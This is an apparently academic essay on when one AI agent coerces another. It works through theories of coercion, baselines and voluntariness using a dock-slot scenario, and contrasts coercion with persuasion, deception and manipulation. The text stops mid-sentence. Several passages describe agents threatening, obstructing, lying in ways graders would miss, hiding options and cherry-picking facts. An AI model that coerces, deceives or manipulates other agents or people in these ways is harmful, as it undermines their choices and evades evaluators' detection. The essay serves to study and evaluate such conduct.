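This would also excuse the drug supplier, because the addict would have had no dose without him. Frankfurt therefore added that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has that person in its power. The person must depend on the proposer for the benefit and need it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and the proposer must demand an unfair price.

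Frankfurt illustrated dependence with a robber's victim who owns magic seven-league boots and can leave instantly, so the robber has no power over him. B would be in a similar position if another company sold equally good forecasts for 1. B could buy them, keep the slot and get 6 − 1 = 5, so it would have no reason to yield for 3.

Whether the terms are fair can also change the verdict. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a judge tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a $50 fine. The judge is threatening him with prison but also making him an offer, because $50 is far less than the judge could fairly demand. We would need a similar standard of fairness to say whether the morning slot, worth 3 to B, is a fair exchange for forecasts worth 4.

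In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objects that this account makes coercion depend on the proposer acting wrongly. He borrows a counterexample from Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and admitting more women may be just, but Zimmerman thinks the threat is still coercive.

The donor is much like A, who also threatens to end a benefit it did not have to provide. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that the donor does not coerce the college, or does so only if the college has nowhere else to find the money. But if Zimmerman is right about the donor, a settled expectation can be enough to make withdrawal a threat. That brings back the problem of the merchant, whose customers also had a settled expectation. Zimmerman answers that the merchant's price is merely unattractive if the customers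 can get a better one elsewhere.

### Wertheimer's two questions

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most prominent account to use a moral baseline. On this account, A's proposal is coercive only if it meets two conditions. First, if B refuses, A will make B worse off than B ought to be, usually by violating B's rights. Second, B has no reasonable choice except to give in.

The question about B's choices is needed because a threat can be wrongful but trivial. The answer also depends on what the threatener demands. A threatened beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, without giving her an acceptable reason to commit murder.

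Suppose A's firm has signed a contract to share its forecasts. A's threat to withhold them is wrongful, but B may still have an acceptable alternative. If B could quickly recover its loss of 4 from A's firm, refusing would be worth 2 + 4 = 6, and B could safely keep the slot. Kiener makes a similar point about consent: a threat to break someone's windows may not invalidate her consent to a contract if she could refuse and claim compensation. But if B's firm would go out of business before any court ruled, B would have no reasonable choice but to yield. Without a contract or some other duty to share, A would not be coercing B, however much B needed the forecasts.

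Wertheimer thought more than one baseline could be useful: what usually happens, how the situation looks to the target, and what the target has a right to. These can differ. Suppose A has shared its forecasts with B for sixty days, B has just read terms of service saying the forecasts will stop tomorrow, and a separate contract entitles B to them for a year. The baseline is 6 based on A's record, 2 based on what B expects, and 6 based on what B has a right to.

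According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer's choice of baseline depended on the question, but he used a moral one to decide whether coercion was wrongful or reduced the target's responsibility. B's own expectations could reasonably serve as the baseline for predicting whether B will resist A's demand, but anyone deciding whether B must honour the handover would need to know about the contract.

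Critics object that a moral baseline excludes legitimate coercion. A police officer who says "Drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman even if she is right to do so. Defenders answer with a pair of cases that Kiener describes. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems to coerce his employee, whereas one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not, and the difference between them is moral. Critics can reply that both employers use coercion but only the second is justified. That reply also fits the police officer's case, but it implies that much ordinary management is coercion.

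Blackmail is a problem for moral baselines too. A man may be entitled to report a woman's crimes to the police, but not to tell her he will do so unless she joins a clinical trial. Some defenders of moral baselines therefore add that a proposal is illegitimate if it unduly connects the act to the demand. On this view, A might wrong B even if A has no duty to share the forecasts, because they have nothing to do with the slot. But trade regularly connects unrelated things, so we would need a rule for which connections are undue.

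### What would a moral baseline explain?

Zimmerman mainly objects that moral baselines give the wrong explanation of why coercion is wrong. We usually think that coercing people is wrong, at least without a good excuse, because it makes them less free. But if the slave owner's proposal counts as coercive because he already had a duty not to beat the slave, then the broken duty explains why he acts wrongly, and calling the proposal coercive adds nothing to that explanation.

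Zimmerman had in mind a dispute over whether employers coerce workers by offering them a choice between bad jobs and destitution. Socialists and defenders of free markets both thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion depends on whether the employers act within their rights, the two sides must first settle whether capitalism is just, and once they have, the question about coercion hardly matters.

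Nozick's two baselines also require two explanations of what makes coercion wrong. A broken duty could explain what is wrong with the slave owner's proposal, but not with a threat that only upsets a normal expectation. Zimmerman prefers to explain both by the target's desire not to face the choice. Once a robber has threatened to kill his victim, she wants to hand over her money, but she did not want to have to choose between her money and her life. Zimmerman adds that a coercer may wrong people by using their preferences merely as a means to its own ends.

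Defenders of moral baselines reply that we also need to know whether coercion cancels consent or reduces blame, and that pressure often has these effects only when it is wrongful. Kiener reports that opponents of moral baselines often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion has these effects without a value judgement of this kind.

The complaint therefore succeeds against only some uses of a moral baseline. If A breaks a contract to put pressure on B, it would be circular to say that breaking the contract was wrong because it was coercive, and coercive because it was wrong. But the dock's owner must still decide whether B can have its slot back, and the broken contract does not settle that. The owner also needs to know whether the threat made B give up the slot, and whether B had an acceptable alternative.

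### Coercive offers

Zimmerman's own account uses no moral baseline. He accepts that the slave owner is making an offer compared with what would normally happen, but argues that an offer is coercive if the target would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the proposer actively prevents the target from having it. The slave would strongly prefer to be free, and the owner prevents this.

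Zimmerman tests the idea by imagining an island with two factories, both offering terrible jobs. One factory owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and offers him work the next day. In a second version, the other owner finds the man first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper has kept him from the better jobs on the mainland.

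A proposer cannot always excuse itself by saying that it would lose a lot under the better starting point. Zimmerman considers that loss if the proposer is merely declining to help, but not if it is actively keeping the target from something better. Freeing the slave is therefore still feasible even if the owner would lose a great deal.

After the trial week, B neither expects the forecasts nor has a right to them. If B could buy similar forecasts from another seller for 1, it would get 5. Suppose A buys exclusive rights to those forecasts so that B cannot, and then demands the slot in return for access. On Zimmerman's account, this offer is coercive. If the other seller had gone out of business instead, A would at most be exploiting B. Zimmerman makes the same distinction between a trader who corners the market in penicillin and one whose competitors lose their stocks by accident.

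A might also have bought the exclusive rights for its own purposes and only later noticed that B needed them. Zimmerman discusses two prosecutors who bring a serious charge and then offer a plea bargain. One brings the charge because he thinks he can prove it, while the other wants to frighten the defendant into accepting the bargain. Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer, but he is unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention.

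Zimmerman also requires the pressure to be large enough that complying is better than refusing by at least some threshold, which he thinks we cannot specify precisely. He gives this as an unclear case: "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer." The advantage of complying over refusing, c − r, is 3 − 1 = 2 for the threat to obstruct and 3 − 2 = 1 for the withheld forecasts. With a threshold of 1.5, A could coerce B by threatening to obstruct but not by withholding its forecasts, whatever baseline we chose.

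Anderson suggests that this disagreement about offers may be mostly verbal. If A has cut B off from other forecasts, we could say that cutting B off was the coercion and that the offer only took advantage of it. An auditor would have to look at the same evidence whichever description we use. Reading A's message would not be enough, because it would look the same whether or not A had bought the exclusive rights.

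A more serious problem comes from two cases that a journal editor put to Zimmerman. In one, a thief steals a man's car and offers to return it if he does an unpleasant task. In the other, the man had stolen the car from its owner, who takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases, the person making the offer has removed the man from a situation he prefers. The only important difference is who owns the car. Zimmerman admits that he is unsure about the second case, and says that we may have to give up some intuitions if his theory explains coercion best.

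Software agents could easily end up in the second case. Suppose B has been copying forecasts from A's server without permission. A then locks the server and offers B access in return for the slot. If property rights are irrelevant, this is as coercive as cutting B off from a public source. That is hard to accept, which suggests we cannot always tell who is preventing what without knowing who owns what.

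Joel Feinberg argued that an offer can be coercive even if the proposer did nothing to prevent the recipient from having better options. He imagined a lecherous millionaire who offers to pay for the treatment that will save a woman's child, on the condition that she has sex with him. She has no other way to pay. The millionaire did not cause the child's illness or the woman's poverty, but Feinberg thought the offer was coercive because it left her "no choice" but to accept it or suffer something unacceptable.

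On Zimmerman's account, the millionaire exploits the woman without coercing her. The same is true on Wertheimer's account if the millionaire has no duty to pay for the treatment. His proposal seems to meet Frankfurt's conditions for a threat, since she depends on him, desperately needs the treatment, and he demands something improper in return. Under Nozick's baselines, the proposal is an offer if she could neither expect the money nor claim it as a right.

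Feinberg measured coercion by how unwelcome the alternatives are to the target and how much pressure the target is under, so he did not need a baseline. Withholding the forecasts would put B under the same pressure whether or not A had a duty to share them. But critics object that an extremely tempting offer could create as much pressure as a threat. If A offered 30 for the slot, B would get 33 by accepting and 6 by refusing, a difference of 27. The threat to obstruct creates a difference of only 2, so by this measure the offer would be more coercive than the threat.

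Feinberg designed his account mainly for people pressed into consenting to something harmful, which makes his emphasis on pressure more reasonable. The woman's consent may be worthless no matter who caused her situation. But that does not show that the millionaire threatened her, and exploitation already explains much of what is wrong with his offer.

### Baselines for artificial agents

To apply these ideas to software, an evaluator has to turn each baseline into a payoff. The evaluator could remove A from the dock altogether, or leave A running as before but block the message. It could also work out what both agents would do in equilibrium if A could make no proposal, find the worst that A could do to B, or look up what the dock's rules require. Here are the results if obstruction is the worst thing A can do and the rules forbid it:

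| Baseline | B's payoff from keeping the slot (n) | Obstruct (r = 1) | Withhold forecasts (r = 2) | Pay 3.5 (r = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction with A | 2 | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Status quo, with A sharing | 6 | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Equilibrium, if sharing slightly benefits A | 6 | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Equilibrium, if sharing slightly costs A | 2 | Threat | Offer | Offer |
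| Worst A can do if B keeps the slot | 1 | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Rules require A to share | 6 | Threat | Threat | Offer |
| Rules don't require A to share | 2 | Threat | Offer | Offer |

The payment is an offer under every baseline here, because B can refuse it and still have 6. The threat to obstruct is a threat under every baseline except the one set at the worst A can do to B. Under that baseline, no proposal counts as a threat, because none could leave B with less.

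Game theorists usually calculate something slightly different, the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff A can force on B when B responds as well as it can. If A can only obstruct the morning slot, B can respond by yielding, so B's minmax payoff is 3. With 3 as the baseline, obstruction and withholding both count as threats, but some other threats don't. Suppose A demands half the mornings, which would lower B's payoff from 6 to 4.5, and threatens a nuisance that would lower it to 4. B would give in because 4.5 is better than 4, but the nuisance wouldn't count as a threat because 4 is above the baseline.

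Whether A's obstruction counts as a threat also depends on property rights. If A's firm owned the only road to the dock and had a right to close it, B would be entitled to only 1, so A would be making an offer to let B through. If we compare with the status quo instead, closing the road would still be a threat, as the donor's demand is.

The verdict on the forecasts changes most often. It depends on whether the baseline includes sharing, and we can't always determine that from the equilibrium. In the original payoffs, A gets 2 whether it shares or not, so either choice is possible in equilibrium. A tiny benefit or cost to A from sharing would determine which it chooses. If the two agents deal with each other repeatedly, A might share even at a small cost because it expects favours in return.

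The status quo is easy to measure, but an agent can easily manipulate it. Suppose A obstructs B every morning for a month, then proposes to stop if B gives up the slot. B has been getting 1, so A appears to be making an offer, just as the slave owner does. If A were absent from the dock, B would get 2, which shows that the proposal is a threat.

Removing A creates a different problem, because the result depends on when we remove it. Suppose B's firm closed its own forecasting department after A promised to supply forecasts indefinitely. If we remove A today, B gets 2. If we remove A from the beginning, B still has its own forecasts and might get 5. A is making an offer on the first comparison, but on the second it is threatening B with a loss that B faces only because it relied on A.

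We must also decide whether to remove one agent or every agent that behaves the same way. Zimmerman raises this question about wages. If every employer offers the same bad wage, removing one employer's offer changes little for the worker, but removing the whole practice might leave her much better off. Suppose ten firms at the dock use copies of A, and each copy will share forecasts only with firms that give up their morning slots. If we removed one copy, B would still face the same demand from the other nine. If none of the copies had this policy, some might share their forecasts freely. An evaluator who tests only one copy at a time would miss the pressure they create together.

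The two firms can prevent much of this trouble by agreeing in advance whether A must share its forecasts, how much notice it must give before stopping, and whether it may demand anything in return. If A usually keeps to the agreement, the treatment B can predict will normally be the treatment A owes it. A could still break the agreement to put pressure on B, but it could no longer present the threat as the end of a favour.

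## Must the target act unwillingly, and can an AI agent do so?

A baseline can show what B would lose by refusing, but not whether B yields against its will. When A threatens to obstruct, B compares 3 with 1 and takes 3 because that best serves its objective, so it is hard to see how B acts unwillingly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion, Thomas Aquinas held that nobody can do the same thing voluntarily and under coercion, because coercion goes against the will. But he was thinking of someone dragged away by force. He thought a person who acts from fear of violence still acts voluntarily. Thomas Hobbes agreed, and wrote that "covenants extorted by fear are valid". That principle alone would bind B to give up the slot.

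### What makes a choice unwilling?

Modern philosophers have looked for a sense in which a robber's victim acts unwillingly even though she chooses to hand over her wallet. Harry Frankfurt's account relies on the fact that people have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. In "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973), he argued, roughly, that a threat coerces someone when it moves her through a desire that she can't resist and would rather not act on.

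However, the victim may approve of her motive, believing that anyone facing a gun should be moved by the desire to stay alive. Frankfurt could reply that she approves only because there is a gun, but then she is objecting to her situation rather than her motive, which is close to Zimmerman's view.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), was concerned with whether people shape their own lives. He thought this required suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Threats and bad luck both take away options, but Raz thought coercion did more damage to autonomy because it also subjects one person's will to another's.

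Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, develops a similar idea. In one of his cases, a person says they will end a relationship unless their partner leaves a religious community. The partner cannot imagine a worthwhile life without them. Anyone may end a relationship, so on a rights-based account there is no coercion here. Garnett thinks the partner who complies may still suffer coercion, because living under another's will in this way is bad for a person.

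Serena Olsaretti looks at the target's options instead. According to *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008), she holds that people act non-voluntarily if they act as they do because they have no acceptable alternative, and voluntarily otherwise. Olsaretti illustrates this with two women. Daisy wants to leave her city and is free to go, since nobody stops her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die in the surrounding desert. Wendy is not free to leave, because she lives behind a fence she cannot cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

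Olsaretti wants an objective standard for what is acceptable, and suggests well-being. If the standard were subjective, as Colburn points out, a man who found every drink except champagne unacceptable would drink champagne non-voluntarily at parties.

The target's beliefs still matter, because they affect why she acts. Colburn imagines a robber who threatens two bank managers. Hilda opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily, even though the gun is empty and she could have refused safely. Grace has heard about this and thinks the gun is empty again, but she opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though the gun is loaded this time and refusing would have got her shot.

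### Unwilling choices without coercion, and coercive threats without unwilling choices

Daisy has no acceptable alternative to staying, but the desert does not coerce her. Similarly, suppose a storm damages the approach to the dock, so that B would get 1 by keeping the morning slot and 3 by moving to the afternoon, and B moves. B faces the same payoffs as it did under A's threat, so if the threat made B's choice non-voluntary, the storm does too.

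Some philosophers would say that the storm coerces B. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, lists Frankfurt and Feinberg among those who think natural conditions can coerce. This makes sense if coercion depends only on the target's motives or the pressure on it. But Kiener notes that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing. Raz's condition of independence helps explain why, since the storm leaves B with few options but nobody is demanding anything of B.

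A threat can also fail to make B choose unwillingly. B might refuse, or, like Grace, assume A is bluffing and comply for its own reasons.

Colburn argues that Olsaretti's definition needs a further restriction. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond jumps in because leaving it to drown would be unacceptable. If any kind of unacceptability counted, he would save the baby non-voluntarily, and we could not hold him responsible for it. Colburn therefore counts only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. The harm must be more than we could reasonably expect her to bear.

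Colburn also says we should judge each option on its own merits, so an option does not become unacceptable just because another is much better. So the fact that 3 is better than 1 does not show that B acted non-voluntarily. We also need to know whether B's firm could manage with 1.

### The coercer's power

Frankfurt, Raz and Olsaretti all begin with the target, but Anderson thinks we should begin with the coercer. He complains that Nozick requires little of the coercer beyond making a threat with the right beliefs and intentions. A man with a gun and a child with an obvious water pistol could both do that, but only the man can coerce anyone.

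Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, defines coercion by the power to stop others from acting. Someone who can imprison or injure a person can prevent her from doing almost anything, so he can make obedience a necessary step towards whatever she wants to do. On this account, one agent coerces another when it deliberately uses such power to constrain what the other can do, either directly or through a threat. The target does not have to feel any pressure, so laws against murder are coercive even if the people who obey them would never have killed anyone.

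Anderson also uses power to explain why a threat is credible. Suppose a man demands $50 from a car owner and threatens to smash the car with a sledgehammer. Anderson asks why the owner cannot keep the car in a garage, retaliate or rely on the police, and what the man would lose by carrying out his threat. We can ask the same questions about the dock. If B could have A's trucks towed within minutes, B's real payoff from refusing was higher than 1.

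Anderson's account and Nozick's agree about ordinary robberies but disagree about several versions of the dock example. In all but the last row of this table, A has the kind of power Anderson requires.

| What happens at the dock | Nozick | Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses to yield, and A obstructs | Attempted coercion | Coercion |
| A breaks into the booking system and moves B's deliveries | Not coercion, because B does not act | Coercion |
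| A has obstructed every firm that refused it, and B yields before A asks | Not coercion, unless A's record counts as a threat | Coercion, if A is using its record to get its way |
| A threatens B, which was going to yield anyway | Not coercion | Coercion |
| B yields, though it could easily have had the trucks towed | Coercion, if B yields to avoid obstruction | Not coercion |

In his 2008 article, Anderson says that whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the target's mood, which seems too slight a difference to decide whether coercion took place. But he does not count a failed threat as coercion if it is trivial or nobody could believe it, because the person making it lacks the necessary power. Bluffs are harder for him to explain, because a bluffer may have no power of their own. He answers that bluffers borrow power from those they imitate. A robber with a fake gun succeeds because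 other robbers have used real ones, and threats of that kind would stop working if too many people bluffed.

**Direct force.** When A moves B's deliveries itself, B makes no choice, willing or unwilling. Kiener calls force applied to a person's body physical coercion, and contrasts it with volitional coercion, in which the victim acts to avoid harm. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a course handout on Feinberg, ranks bodily compulsion as the most forceful way to make someone act. The working definition used here covers force only when it gets the target to comply. A therefore coerces B if it locks B out of the booking system until B agrees to give up the slot, but not if it takes the slot by force, because B then hasn't been made to do anything.

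Anderson, in *Coercion in Employment*, observes that once workers know their boss fires people who displease him, he can make demands without stating a threat, because they can infer it. They may even guess what he wants before he asks. A programmer with several good job offers nearby is in a different position, because her employer cannot keep her from anything she needs. Anderson also doesn't count demands that the business makes necessary, such as turning up for work, as coercion. The boss coerces his workers when he uses his power for purposes of his own choosing, such as demanding sex.

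An auditor who read only the messages between A and B might therefore find only a polite request and a quick agreement. To find out whether A was relying on its power, the auditor would have to check what A did to firms that refused and whether B had another dock to use. Power alone does not make a request coercive, however. Anderson says a large man and a small woman can deal with each other as equals if he gives her good reason to believe that he won't use his strength against her.

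Anderson's account seems too strict because it makes power so important. If B's firm has access to several docks, A can spoil one morning's deliveries but cannot stop B from doing much else. Anderson might then deny that A coerces B, even though B would yield only because A threatened it with a substantial loss of 5. His account is more useful for deciding which agents have too much control over a dock than for deciding whether B should get its slot back.

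### What carries over to an artificial target?

These philosophers were writing about people. One simple argument against applying their accounts to software is that a threat can coerce a person only if she is aware of it, and coercion is objectionable largely because it overrides her autonomy. We do not know whether AI agents are aware of anything, and an agent that gets all its goals from others has no obvious autonomy to override.

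Garnett separates two uses of the word "coercion". Sometimes we call an act coercive to show that the coercer did wrong, that the victim is not fully responsible, or that an agreement should not bind her. At other times we mean that the act makes the victim's life go worse. The argument works better against the second use, because if B has no experiences, it may have no life that can go worse. But the dock's owner could still have good reason to penalise A, or to cancel the agreement between the two firms.

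As for harm, Smith and colleagues replace felt harm with what they call functional dependencies. An agent may feel nothing when it suffers a loss, but it can depend on finishing its task, using its tools or keeping up its performance record, and it can act to protect them. A could threaten B's task by blocking deliveries, its tools by locking it out of the booking system, or its record by filing complaints that lower its reliability score. (Some losses would fall on B's principal rather than on B.)

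A dependency matters only if it affects what B does. If B ignores its reliability score, A gains nothing by threatening to lower it. An evaluator could test this by lowering the score in some runs and seeing whether B tries to prevent it.

Anderson gives another reason to think harm does not have to be felt. He says violence matters partly because it leaves people unable to pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Losing the booking system could do the same to B. But B has a narrow job, so a small technical fault could stop nearly everything it does. An evaluator should therefore also ask how much the lost work matters.

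Awareness is harder to test, but we can check whether B responds to what A announces. If B yields when it reads the threat but keeps the slot when the same message is garbled, the content of the threat is affecting its choice. A thermostat would fail this test, but B could pass it without understanding the message as a threat. B might treat A's trucks like the storm, as something that happens when it keeps the slot. The evaluator could therefore check whether B does things that make sense only with another agent, such as making a counter-offer, reporting A, or holding out so that A won't try again.

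Frankfurt's account does not transfer easily to an agent with no desires about its own desires. A designer could give B a rule against yielding to threats and say that B acts unwillingly whenever it breaks the rule. But under that definition, a designer could make B impossible to coerce just by leaving out the rule and so making B compliant.

Raz's idea of independence applies better to AI agents if we ask only whether B is independent of A. B's principal can set all of B's goals without giving A any say over how B pursues them. The evaluator could keep A's threat the same and vary the demand. Since refusing would leave B with 1, B will accept any demand that leaves it with more than 1. Within that range, what B does depends on what A wants. The storm doesn't give A this control over B. An offer gives A some control, since B will accept 3.5 to do anything that lowers its payoff by less than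 3.5. But B can ignore the offer and keep its payoff of 6.

### Can B have "no acceptable alternative"?

Olsaretti's definition is easier to apply to B than Frankfurt's, because B has options and an objective for comparing them. Let U(o) be B's estimate of how well an option o would serve its objective, and let t be the lowest acceptable value. We could say that B yields non-voluntarily if:

1. U(o) < t for every option o that B knows about, other than yielding; and
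2. B yields for that reason.

This definition does not mention experience. Suppose t is 2. If A threatens to obstruct, B can get only 1 by keeping the slot, which is less than t and so unacceptable. If A instead threatens to withhold its forecasts, B can get 2 by keeping the slot, which is just acceptable. B still yields, because yielding gets it 3, but it does so voluntarily. The definition uses B's estimates because B, like Hilda, may yield to a threat that A could not have carried out.

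The choice of t must be justified by something outside B. Adding 100 to all of B's payoffs would not change any of its choices, so the number 2 means nothing unless it stands for something, such as the fewest deliveries that would keep B's firm open. B should not set t either, because it could set it unreasonably high, like the man who only drinks champagne.

The second condition causes a deeper problem, because an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff could never meet it. Suppose B is such an agent, and yielding gives it 3. B yields when refusing would give it 1, which is unacceptable, but it would also yield if refusing gave it 2.5, which is acceptable. In both cases it yields because 3 is higher, so t plays no part in its decision.

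Another agent might first rule out any option with a serious risk of a payoff below 2, then compare what is left. Both agents would yield if obstruction were certain, but an evaluator could tell them apart by making it uncertain. If the probability that A will obstruct is 0.5, below B's critical risk of 0.6, the agent that maximises its expected payoff will refuse. The cautious agent will yield, because it has ruled out refusing. Asking the agents for their reasons may not work as well. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, overseers that approved a request never cited an explicit threat as their reason.

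It would be odd if A could coerce the cautious agent but not the other one. Both lose the slot because A threatened them, and both would otherwise have kept it for 6. Coercion should therefore not require B to reason in terms of having "no acceptable alternative", though the phrase usefully describes how badly off a threat leaves B and may help decide whether to hold B to the agreement.

A better test of unwillingness is whether B would rather not have faced the choice. Zimmerman thought the robber's victim minded having to face it, and we can measure this preference without knowing whether B minds anything. B gets 6 if A makes no threat and 3 if A makes one, so B would give up as much as 3 to avoid the threat. It would give up as much as 0.5 to keep A's offer of 3.5 open, since the offer raises its payoff from 6 to 6.5. The test does not identify coercion on its own, because B would also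 give up as much as 3 to avoid the storm. The threat differs from the storm in that A created the choice to get B to yield.

B can therefore make the best choice available and still be a victim of coercion. A's threat relies on B to choose well, because threatening an agent that could not work out that 3 is better than 1 would be pointless. If choosing well ruled out coercion, A could coerce only agents that made mistakes.

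## How can mere influence be told apart from coercion?

An agent that chooses well responds to more than threats. B would also give up the morning slot for a convincing argument, a large enough payment, or a lie it could not check. Its move to the afternoon looks the same in each case, so researchers usually sort influence by how it works.

| Route | What A does | What changes for B |
|---|---|---|
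| True information | Shows B that the afternoon is worth 7 | B corrects its estimate from 3 to 7 |
| False belief | Claims that the afternoon is worth 7, when it is worth 3 | B wrongly raises its estimate from 3 to 7 |
| Weakness in reasoning | Sends B a booking form with the afternoon already ticked | B accepts the default without comparing the slots |
| Added benefit | Offers 3.5 for the slot | Yielding rises from 3 to 6.5 |
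| Removed option | Books the morning before B can renew it | B can no longer keep the slot |
| Imposed cost | Threatens to obstruct | Keeping the slot falls from 6 to 1 |

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Smith and colleagues define influence between agents as deliberately steering another agent's behaviour towards an intended outcome by affecting how it decides, rather than by physical force. They list three kinds of influence, which are persuasion by information or argument, deception by false premises, and coercion by threatened or imposed penalties. None of these covers a payment, which is neither an argument nor a penalty.

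They treat deception as a separate skill because a deceiver must work out what the target cannot check and then keep its story consistent. Their graders detect it by looking for statements that the scenario's documents contradict, including false statements about the speaker's own abilities. The graders don't count claims that the documents neither confirm nor contradict, so they would miss the lie if A invented a faster afternoon crew and the dock kept no record of its crews.

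El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) draw the lines differently in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which is about AI systems that influence people. They use "persuasion" for any influence that the target could in theory resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, which includes deception, exploits biases in reasoning or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the target's decision-making. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm.

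Coercion is hard to identify by how irresistible an incentive is. B would find an offer of 30 for the slot harder to resist than the threat to obstruct, and critics made this objection to Feinberg. El-Sayed and colleagues list threats among manipulative strategies, giving the example of an AI system that ends a conversation if the user does not comply. But a threat need not exploit a bias, since B can yield to one by reasoning correctly.

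*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws the main difference this way: manipulation damages the target's ability to decide, while coercion leaves that ability intact and relies on it. An evaluator could therefore tell them apart by asking B to compare its options again more carefully. On the booking form, B would then untick the afternoon, because the morning is worth 6 to it and the afternoon 3, but faced with the threat it would still yield.

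Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the target knows what is happening. If the target is aware of the influence, it is persuasion when the target meaningfully assents to it and coercion otherwise. If the target is unaware, it may be manipulation, though they admit that it is hard to say how much the target must fail to notice.

True statements can manipulate too. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes. A could do something similar by listing every recent morning delay and no afternoon ones. El-Sayed and colleagues call this kind of selection cherry-picking and count it as a way of altering the setting in which someone chooses. Smith and colleagues count framings as persuasion, so on their definitions A would merely be persuading B if everything it said was true.

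All of these count as mere influence under the working definitions, so a designer who removed every threat from A's behaviour would still have to deal with lies and selective lists.

### Is hiding an option coercive?

The definitions differ most clearly on hidden options. Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, in which A coerces B by limiting B's acceptable choices to one. They suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over people who rely on it by hiding some results to serve its own objectives.

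London and Heidari (2023) would call this deception. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, they say that one way to deceive someone is to keep them from learning that an option is available.

Suppose A runs the web page where firms renew their slots, and leaves B's morning slot off the list. B sees only the afternoon slot and books it. This seems to be coercion under Wood's definition, since B can find only one option. But B does not know that A influenced its choice, so by Carroll and colleagues' own awareness test, A has manipulated B.

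London and Heidari seem to be right about this case, because telling B the truth would undo what A did. B would ask for the morning slot and get its 6. If A had instead threatened to obstruct, B would already know about the morning slot, and knowing would not help.

The same test distinguishes hiding an option from removing it. If A booked the morning slot for itself before B could renew, B can't have the slot even if it learns all about it. Under Wood's definition, this would again be coercion if only the afternoon is left. But A has not asked B for anything, so B has nothing to comply with. A would coerce B if it took the slot to demand something for its return, and B gave in.

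London and Heidari come close to a formal definition of coercion. They write Q for the set of ways of living and acting open to a person. Someone coerces her by using force, or threatening to make her worse off, to get her to choose from a restricted part of Q. A threat is coercive when it replaces Q with a new set, Q′, that she regards as worse in some respect, and the person making the threat has no independent right to impose the change.

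B's options can be written in the same way, with payoffs standing in for B's view of what is better:

- At the start, Q = {keep: 6, yield: 3}.
- If A threatens to obstruct, Q′ = {keep: 1, yield: 3}.
- If A offers 3.5, Q′ = {keep: 6, yield: 6.5}.
- If A hides the morning slot, Q′ = Q, and only B's knowledge of the set changes.

This notation shows why hiding an option differs from penalising it. But the condition about rights makes the account a moral one, so it has the same difficulties as Wertheimer's. London and Heidari say in a footnote that prison officials may coerce inmates without acting wrongly, because the officials have a prior right to restrict them. Yet under their definition, that right would mean that the officials were not coercing the inmates.

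### Influence as a by-product

An agent can also change another's behavior unintentionally. Suppose the dock has one forklift. A uses it every morning at its own bay, where it is worth 2 to A, and A has no use for B's slot. Without the forklift, the morning slot is worth only 2.5 to B, so B moves to the afternoon, which is worth 3. B may well know why it had to move, and resent it, but A has not coerced B. So influence is not coercion just because the affected agent knows about it and does not agree to it.

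Smith and colleagues leave such cases out of their study because they are interested in deliberate influence. Researchers who label the behaviour of agents in games must deal with them, because rivals constantly get in each other's way. *Fig* (2026) defines cooperation as coordinating with another agent for a mutually beneficial outcome, and exploitation as gaining an advantage from a loophole, an oversight or a gap between the stated rules and the enforced ones. Ordinary competent play counts as cooperation or exploitation only if it meets the definition. A's use of the forklift is ordinary competent play, but if the dock's rules reserved the forklift for B on Mondays and nobody enforced them, A would be exploiting that gap by using it then.

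A uses the forklift whether B stays or moves. Under the threat, A will obstruct if B keeps the slot but not if B yields. An evaluator can check whether A's conduct depends on B's choice by fixing that choice each way and watching what A does.

This dependence does not prove that A is making a threat. A's payment of 3.5 also depends on B selling, and a considerate agent might use the forklift only when B does not need it. A might also be at fault without any such dependence, for example if it hired the forklift at a loss every morning just to drive B out.

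*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) shows how hard it is to write these distinctions into a rule. It studies negotiations over shared resources, in which the result is annulled if the agents together take too much. Its coding rule counts language as threatening if an agent states or implies that the partner will suffer for not complying, uses coercive or punitive language or an ultimatum, and aims the pressure at the partner's behaviour. A neutral explanation that taking too much leads to annulment does not count "unless it is used coercively".

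That exception is circular, because the person applying the rule must already be able to recognise coercion. The rule's example is more helpful. One agent tells its partner that unless the partner leaves it the stone, it will take all the stone and both will have their results annulled. The annulment rule applies to everyone, but this agent is proposing to trigger it, and only if its partner refuses.

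### How far does B's behaviour shift?

Causal influence can also be measured numerically. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what another agent does after A's actual action with what it would do on average across the actions A might have taken. For A's influence on B, the formula is

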